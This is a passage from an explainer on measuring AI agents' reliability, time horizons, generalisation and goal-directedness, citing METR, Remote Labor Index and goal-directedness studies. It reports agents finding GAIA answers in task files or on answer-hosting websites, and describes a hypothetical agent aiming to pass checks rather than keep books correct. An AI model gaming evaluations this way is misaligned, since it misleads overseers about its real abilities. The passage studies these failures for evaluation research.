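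Rabanser and colleagues think reliability metrics are still needed, because current models are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and researchers keep writing harder ones. They accept that more capable models could eventually make the metrics unnecessary if they never failed, since a perfect agent would be consistent. They also think that how reliable an agent must be depends on how independently it works. A programmer who reviews every suggestion may find an agent useful even if it fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks, but the same agent might be unacceptable if its work took effect without review.

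### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how reliability changes with the length of a task, which GAIA and τ-bench were not designed to show. It has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and at least 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

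In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and 50.5% on the middle two groups, and was 52.1% on the longest. The strongest models declined much less. DeepSeek V3, for example, fell from 93% to 80%. The models that did best on short tasks did not always do best on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, behind three other models.

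Agents' scores fell much more on longer tasks in some kinds of work than in others. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completing parts of a task, and on this measure the average score for software work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. The average fell from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. One reason is that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The time a task takes a person is therefore a better guide to its difficulty for agents in some fields than in others.

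The other scaffold gave the agent a notepad, whose contents it saw again at every step. The notepad didn't improve the long-task score of any of the ten models, and it lowered some models' scores.

### The half-life model

Agents could do worse on long tasks simply because there are more opportunities to make a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a model. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. As in radioactive decay, a constant hazard produces a half-life. The probability that an agent with half-life h completes a task of length t is:

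S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life, h, is the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. The 90% horizon is therefore about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

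Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any of them usually means failing the whole task because agents rarely recover. A curve based on this idea fitted METR's original results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts that an agent's horizon at 80% success will be 0.32 times its horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those results, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

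Some later evidence also supports a steady risk. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs on families of tasks, with tasks of different lengths in each family. Geometric decay, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, the agent did well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. But the study compared geometric decay only with a straight line and a threshold, so it would not have detected a risk that changes gradually.

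Other results fit the constant-hazard model less well. The published version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts AI models' 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of their 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about a third. A later reanalysis of METR's data used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. Because of this result, Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

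Khanal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that success falls faster than a constant risk per step would predict. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks, from which they predicted 33% success on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, but they observed 22%. Their prediction assumed that these tasks were about four times as long as the shortest ones. In human time they are at least six times as long, which lowers the prediction to 19% or less. DeepSeek V3's results contradict their conclusion more clearly. It solved 93% of tasks of up to 5 minutes, so with a constant risk per step it should solve at most about 17% of tasks that take 2 hours or more, but it solved 80%.

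### Does the risk fall during a task?

If an agent's risk of failure really falls as it works, a manager could concentrate on the first hour of a long job and worry less about the tenth. But a curve of success against task length can't show whether the risk falls, because an apparent fall may come from mixing tasks of different difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this limitation for both the logistic and Weibull curves.

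Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each kind of task. The agent's overall success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the first figure would predict 53%, 28% and 8% for the longer tasks. Success declines much more slowly because nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on the easy kind. Someone who saw only the overall figures might think that the agent's hazard falls as it works, even though it stays constant on every task.

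Repeated runs can show whether the hazard stays constant during a task. If it does, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. An agent's pass^2 at any length should therefore equal its single-run success rate at twice that length, even for a mixture of tasks. In the example, both are 45%. Pass^2 would be lower than the single-run rate at twice the length if the hazard fell during a task, and higher if it rose.

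Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For each of the five strongest models in METR's original collection, the results pointed towards a rising hazard. Zhao also cites a related result from Merlet Echavarría. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of four successes in a row is, on average, about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

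The evidence for a rising hazard is not very strong, though. In Time Horizon 1.1, the rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Even a convincing result could arise because difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. To tell which explanation is right, testers would need to run the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

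The half-life model is therefore too simple to describe success across different tasks, though it may still describe a single task reasonably well. An employer estimating how likely an agent is to complete its next assignment needs the overall curve, while a manager deciding when to check on a running agent needs to know how the hazard changes.

### The 99% horizon

These disagreements matter most at high success rates. Consider an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. METR's logistic curve can match both figures, and so can a Weibull curve with a k of about 0.46. A half-life can't, because a half-life of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours. The three curves give these horizons:

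| Success rate | Logistic curve | Weibull curve | Half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 11 seconds | 4 seconds | 10 minutes |

The logistic figure for 99% extends the drop from 12 hours at 50% success to 1 hour at 80%, which is about 3.6 halvings of task length. On the logistic curve, the number of halvings below the 50% horizon is proportional to the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is 1.386 at 80% and 4.595 at 99%. The 99% horizon is therefore about 11.9 halvings below 12 hours, or about 11 seconds. With a constant hazard, the failure rate on short tasks is nearly proportional to their length, so reaching 99% takes only about 6.1 halvings.

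In eleven seconds a person can read the total on an invoice, while in ten minutes they might match the invoice to an order and record it. An employer who needs 99% success would therefore delegate very different tasks depending on which curve they used. The logistic curve also gives a 99.9% horizon of about 0.2 seconds, which is too short for any task. This suggests that neither curve is reliable so far from the success rates at which testers fitted it.

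The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shapes, the agent's successors would reach a 99% horizon of 12 hours in about 22 months under the half-life model and in about three and a half years under the logistic curve. A law that took effect when agents matched people at 50% success could therefore apply years before one that required 99%.

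More data from ordinary benchmarks wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. In this example, the logistic and Weibull curves give the same horizons at 50% and 80% and differ by only two minutes at 90%. The two curves fit METR's actual results about equally well, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. METR concluded in its original paper that its task collection was too small to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

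The very short tasks that could settle the question would also have to be almost free of errors. If the answer key is wrong for 1 task in 100, a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time. Of τ-bench's original 50 tasks, 24 were faulty, which suggests that this is a serious problem in practice.

### What it takes to prove 99%

A company could avoid choosing a curve by testing the agent directly on tasks of the length it cares about. To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, the company would need about 300 runs in a row without a failure. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99^n chance of completing n independent runs without a failure, and this chance falls below 5% at 299 runs.

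Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would have a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The company could allow one failure, but it would then need 473 runs. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. Running ten tasks thirty times each would produce 300 results, but they would mostly show whether the agent can do those ten tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found agreement between runs in METR's data, which shows how little new information a repeat can add. To support a claim about a whole kind of work, the company needs close to 300 distinct tasks that fairly represent that work.

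This takes a lot of human work when the tasks are long. If each task takes a person 40 hours, one human attempt at each of the 300 would take 12,000 hours, or six years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. METR typically has about four people attempt a task, which would raise the total to 48,000 hours, or 24 years of work. The company would need these attempts to show that the tasks take people 40 hours and to find out how often competent people fail at them, though not to count the agent's failures.

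Writing the tasks may be harder than paying people to attempt them, since each task needs a reliable way to check a week's work. Companies can instead collect results from agents already in use, provided someone checks the work. But at 20 tasks a month, the bookkeeping agent would need 15 months to complete 300, and its supplier might well have replaced the model by then.

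## Generalisation: from tested tasks to unfamiliar work

Even 300 successes in a row would only show that an agent can do work like those 300 tasks. Generalisation is how far its performance carries over to untested work. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has passed tests on ordinary invoices. It may then meet a new task of the same sort, such as an invoice with an unusual discount, or a task in another field, such as designing a brochure. Conditions may also change during a job, as when the sales-tax rate changes on 1 July.

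The boundary between a new task and a new field isn't always clear. Processing an invoice in a foreign currency could count as another invoice task or as a currency accounting task, depending on how the tester describes the original tasks. METR similarly acknowledges, in its January note on the limits of time horizons, that it hasn't precisely defined the range of work from which it draws its tasks, and that other reasonable choices could produce quite different trends.

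### New tasks of the same sort

METR's confidence intervals estimate how much a horizon would vary if METR drew its whole task collection again, so they are partly forecasts about new tasks. The change to Time Horizon 1.1 partly tested those forecasts. METR (2026) lists old and new horizons for seven models, and six of the new horizons fell inside the old intervals. The exception, a version of GPT-4, fell just below its interval. The test was fairly easy, though, because about two-thirds of the tasks came from the old collection.

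A test score is a poor guide to how an agent will do on unfamiliar work if the agent had access to the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. It often happens in training, when a model learns from a copy of the test, but an agent with files and a web browser can also find answers during a run. Rabanser and colleagues found several ways this could happen when they audited their scaffold for GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

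Princeton explains that the file containing each GAIA task also contained the correct answer. The scaffold gave the agent only the task, but the agent could open the folder and read the whole file. The locations of attached files included GAIA's name, so an agent could tell which test it was taking. Many GAIA tasks also require web browsing, and agents often went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers.

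The team removed the answers from the files and GAIA's name from the file locations, and blocked common websites that host the benchmark. It also found faults that had made the agents look worse than they were. For example, the agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a necessary piece of software.

Looking up an answer can be sensible, as when a bookkeeper finds a colleague's finished reconciliation in a shared folder and uses it. But an agent that succeeds this way may fail on a task whose answer nobody has published.

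### Why clean tasks can mislead

New tasks with no leaked answers can still be much tidier than real work. Witkin quotes METR's original paper on the differences: a program scores every task, no other people or agents take part, and very few tasks penalise mistakes. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

An agent can look more dependable than it is when its mistakes are easy to correct. If it recognises a wrong answer, it can try again, but retrying wouldn't help if it had sent a payment that the bank can't reverse.

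The effect of leaving out other people is less predictable. An agent that works alone avoids the coordination that makes many jobs harder, but it also has no colleague to answer questions or send back poor work for correction.

METR has studied automatic scoring most closely. In August 2025, it gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's work passed the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

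Only four of the 15 changes had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or inadequate documentation. METR estimated that fixing one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job. Four changes are too few to show that changes that pass the tests are never mergeable. Even if half of all such changes were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The two projects also had stricter standards than much commercial software.

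A larger study in March 2026 had better judges, because METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models to code from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed each model's merge rate as a percentage of the human rate. For example, a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%.

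Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the code and some didn't solve the problem. On average, the adjusted merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores. The gap seemed to grow over time, but this result was much weaker when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

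METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after the maintainer objected. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the leading models. The results are therefore better evidence of what automatic tests miss than of what current agents can do.

### Work that needs judgement

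In one of the judgement tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR (2026) also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Researchers can use such ratings to compare a model's judgement with people's, but agreement with the raters doesn't prove that the judgement is correct.

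Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR describes the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's employees found none of the designs useful, so a design can apparently meet this bar without being useful. Trends are also hard to draw from such grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain a problem for work that is difficult to check.

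Training probably explains part of the difference between how well agents perform on judgement and on programming. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

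### Time horizons in other fields

METR's own tasks are mostly about software, so *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) uses nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons in other domains. If a benchmark has results for individual tasks or for several levels of difficulty, METR fits its usual logistic curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If there is only an overall score, METR assumes that success falls with task length about as steeply as in its original task collection (β = 0.6) and finds the horizon that would produce that score.

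Suppose an agent completes 20% of a set of tasks that each take a person four minutes. With β = 0.6, its 50% horizon is about 48 seconds. If the true β were 0.3, the horizon would be 10 seconds. These estimates are therefore rough, especially for an agent that does very well or very badly on a benchmark.

In mid-2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop software were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, computer use was nearly two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

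These horizons are long out of date, but they show how misleading a single figure can be. A model with a two-hour horizon in programming might have had a horizon of only two minutes for using a website. METR also found that a horizon made little sense on some benchmarks. When models answered questions about videos, for example, the length of the video hardly affected their success. And the benchmarks left out most of the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

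### Tests built from paid work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on paid projects that freelancers had completed. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which a majority of the evaluators accept the agent's work.

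When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better scaffolds and larger budgets may explain part of this increase. In the new tests, a second agent criticised the work and the first agent then revised it. The testers also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

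Judging this work takes almost as much skill as doing it. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator would have to open the 3D model in design software to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that estimated automation rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, two to three times the human evaluators' figures. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so an AI judge may be useful for comparing them even if its absolute scores are far too high.

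Models do much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from professional occupations, than on the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten the professionals on about 71% of tasks. The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was at most 2.5%.

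Both tests count a tie as a success, so the scoring rule probably explains little of this gap. The kind of work explains it better. GDPval mostly asks for things like documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce largely by writing text or code. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate design software and inspect the results by eye, and the Center for AI Safety considers using such software one of agents' weakest skills. OpenAI found that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

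Task length predicts difficulty fairly well within software, but the type of task matters more across work as varied as the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Agents did no worse on index projects that had taken people longer. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a professional and still beyond an agent, while an agent can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. This may explain why the index looks inconsistent with METR's finding that leading models can do programming tasks that take a person a week.

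Some organisations have tested agents on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) later tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

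Success also varies between tasks inside a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An average would be a poor guide to which of these jobs to delegate.

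### When conditions change during the job

Much less evidence exists on how agents respond when conditions change partway through a job. METR's tasks don't include repeated exchanges with a person, so METR says there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's regular feedback. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with a client. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals may change during a project and it isn't always clear what needs doing.

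The closest evidence comes from the robustness tests by Rabanser and colleagues, but the correct answer stayed the same in all of them. When the sales-tax rate changes in July, the correct answer changes too. An agent could have a perfect robustness score and still charge the wrong tax because it kept using June's rate.

A tester could measure this by changing a rule during a run. Suppose one copy of an agent processes 100 invoices, and the tax rate changes after the fiftieth. A second copy processes the same invoices with the new rate from the start. If the second copy gets 90% of the last fifty right and the first gets only 60%, the 30-point difference is due to the change, since both copies processed the same invoices in runs of the same length. The tester could also vary how the agent can learn of the new rate, since reading an email from the owner is easier than noticing an announcement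 on a government website. Simulated businesses also expose agents to changing conditions, but they test many other abilities at the same time.

### One general ability or many?

If a single general ability explained performance in every field, a model's scores in a few fields would predict the rest, and testers wouldn't need to test every kind of work. Some evidence supports this view. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, which Naam compares to an IQ score. Among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Recent models also rank above older ones on the Remote Labor Index, although its projects are very different from METR's tasks.

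These correlations don't prove that one ability causes success on every kind of task. Newer AI models have usually had more training in many kinds of work, so their scores could rise together even if each skill depended on separate training. Comparing models of a similar age is more informative. In METR's March study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests on almost the same number of software problems (61 and 63 out of 95), but METR judged GPT-5's code to be of substantially lower quality.

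Even a strong general ability wouldn't mean equal performance in every field. Suppose three successive models have horizons of one, two and four hours in programming, and one, two and four minutes in using websites. The two sets of horizons are perfectly correlated, so a tester could use them to predict a fourth model's website horizon from its programming horizon. Without any website results, however, the tester couldn't know that the horizons there were 60 times shorter. For the same reason, a high general score can't show that an agent matches people at work nobody has tested. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index, but neither met the standard Hong applied to an ordinary employee's tasks.

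## Goal-directedness: what it is and whether it can be measured

The straying bookkeeper has the skills for the job but doesn't steadily work to keep the books correct. Researchers call this missing quality goal-directedness, but they define it in two ways. Under the first definition, a system is goal-directed if assuming it has a goal helps predict its behaviour. Under the second, it is goal-directed if it fully uses its abilities to achieve the goal it has been given. The bookkeeper could do well on the first, because assuming its goal is to make the month-end checks pass predicts its behaviour accurately. It could still do badly on the second, because the goal it was given is to keep the books correct.

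### Goals as predictions

Philosophers of science began to take a strong interest in goals in the 1940s, partly because of the rise of cybernetic systems in industry (Tugby, *The property of goal-directedness*, 2024). The philosopher Daniel Dennett later suggested a practical test. We can often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett called the intentional stance. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

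*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so we would still need physics. By contrast, a mechanical description of a program that plays the board game Go would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts the program's moves fairly well.

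Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an agent pursuing some goal, perhaps with mistakes, or that it is a device following fixed rules about how to react to its surroundings. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

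M_g is the probability of the observed actions if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals. M_d is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

In one test, a triangle moved around a small grid that contained four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent rather than a device. When it ran in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because it was so unlikely to reach that balloon by accident.

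In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The triangle came out as almost certainly an agent when the calculation allowed its goal to change, but the device explanation fitted much better when the calculation assumed a single goal. The answer depends on the observer's assumptions as well as the system's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their result a subjective probability.

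### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but it measures how goal-directed a system is towards a particular goal. Its measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and then moves one way or the other. The tester first assumes that the mouse wants the cheese. For each level of success the mouse could have, the tester then finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Including every level avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals.) Finally, the tester finds which of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compares its accuracy with that of random guessing:

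MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, π is the mouse's actual behaviour, and π′ is one of the tester's models of a mouse that wants cheese. The model gives a probability to each decision d in each situation s. The sum covers all the mouse's decisions, and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move the same probability, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin toss would average ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

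A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a tester could make such scores negative, but they leave them positive for simplicity.

MEG's maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so a score can't be read as a percentage. A mouse that makes four separate choices and gets each right 80% of the time scores 0.77, which is more than a perfect mouse that makes only one choice. A perfect agent can also score low if its goal is easy to achieve. In a simulated grid beside a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four. The best possible behaviour then scored lower, because more routes led to the target and reaching it was weaker evidence of a goal.

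A tester who doesn't know a system's goal can try many goals and report the highest score. But any completely predictable system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it did, so the tester has to define goals by their results, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful. Calculating MEG also requires running other behaviours in the same environment, so an employer couldn't calculate it from records of past work alone.

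### Using the abilities it has

MEG can't always distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort. One mouse may go the wrong way 20% of the time because it has poor eyesight, while another sees perfectly but wanders off just as often. If the tester records only where the cheese was and where the mouse went, both mice score 0.19.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score compares the model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

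GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. A model scores 1, or 100%, if it uses its abilities fully, 0 if it does only as well as random choice, and below 0 if it does worse. A score above 1 would mean that the tester had underestimated the model's abilities.

The difficult part is working out what full use of a model's abilities would achieve. Everitt and colleagues do this by splitting a task into subtasks and testing the model on each one separately. They used four tasks in a simulated world of toy blocks:

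| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
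| Combined | Measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers | All of the above |

In Information Gathering, each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block would reduce the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation they added errors from the first step to the blocks' true heights and stacked the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average height of these towers is the height the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did in the first step. They compared this average with the heights of the towers the model built and of towers made from two random blocks.

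Suppose there are four blocks. Two random blocks have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest average 17 cm. If a model should be able to reach 16.8 cm given its measuring errors, but its towers average 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 67%. A model that measures less accurately might be able to reach only 16 cm, and it would score 100% if it reached that height, despite building shorter towers.

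### What the block experiment found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In the Plan and Execute task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Most models didn't use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more.

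A model's ability often didn't match its goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something more general than skill at one puzzle.

The researchers also checked whether the models did worse only because the larger tasks involved more text. When they gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its abilities should have allowed.

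Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts them above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and argues that the test is therefore mostly saturated. If so, it can show little about whether today's much stronger models are more goal-directed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that agents still don't reliably complete whole tasks even when they are good at the subtasks. The block experiment measured this kind of gap, though in harder work the gap could also come from poor planning or from early mistakes that affect later steps.

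A more basic weakness of the method is that it assumes a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a large task. If a model takes only one measurement in both, the tester will conclude that it is bad at measuring, and the model will score 100%. The score therefore detects a model that makes less effort when the task gets bigger, but it can miss one that never makes much effort.

### Looking inside the model

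A model may also make bad decisions because it has misunderstood its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this by combining behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full.

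The researchers varied the size of the grid from 7×7 to 15×15 and the number of walls from none to a full maze. The share of the model's moves that were on a shortest path to the goal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without walls to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to have responded to the task itself rather than to accidental features of the layout.

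However, a useless object did distract the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

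They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70–75% of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but it usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Its predictions gave a rough map of how the model seemed to represent the grid.

The researchers checked the model's mistakes against these maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The share was 88% on grids with few walls and 37% in mazes. Many mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

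The evidence for this is only moderate. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid. Overall, the decoded maps explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did (83% against about 87%). The maps did better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this makes it easier for a move to count as right.

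The study also doesn't establish that the model used the information the probes found. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had worked, the model's behaviour didn't change. It changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain other points.

### Three hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly about systems that are unlike a diligent employee:

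| System | MEG | Use of abilities (GD) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Maximum for keeping the temperature steady | 100% |
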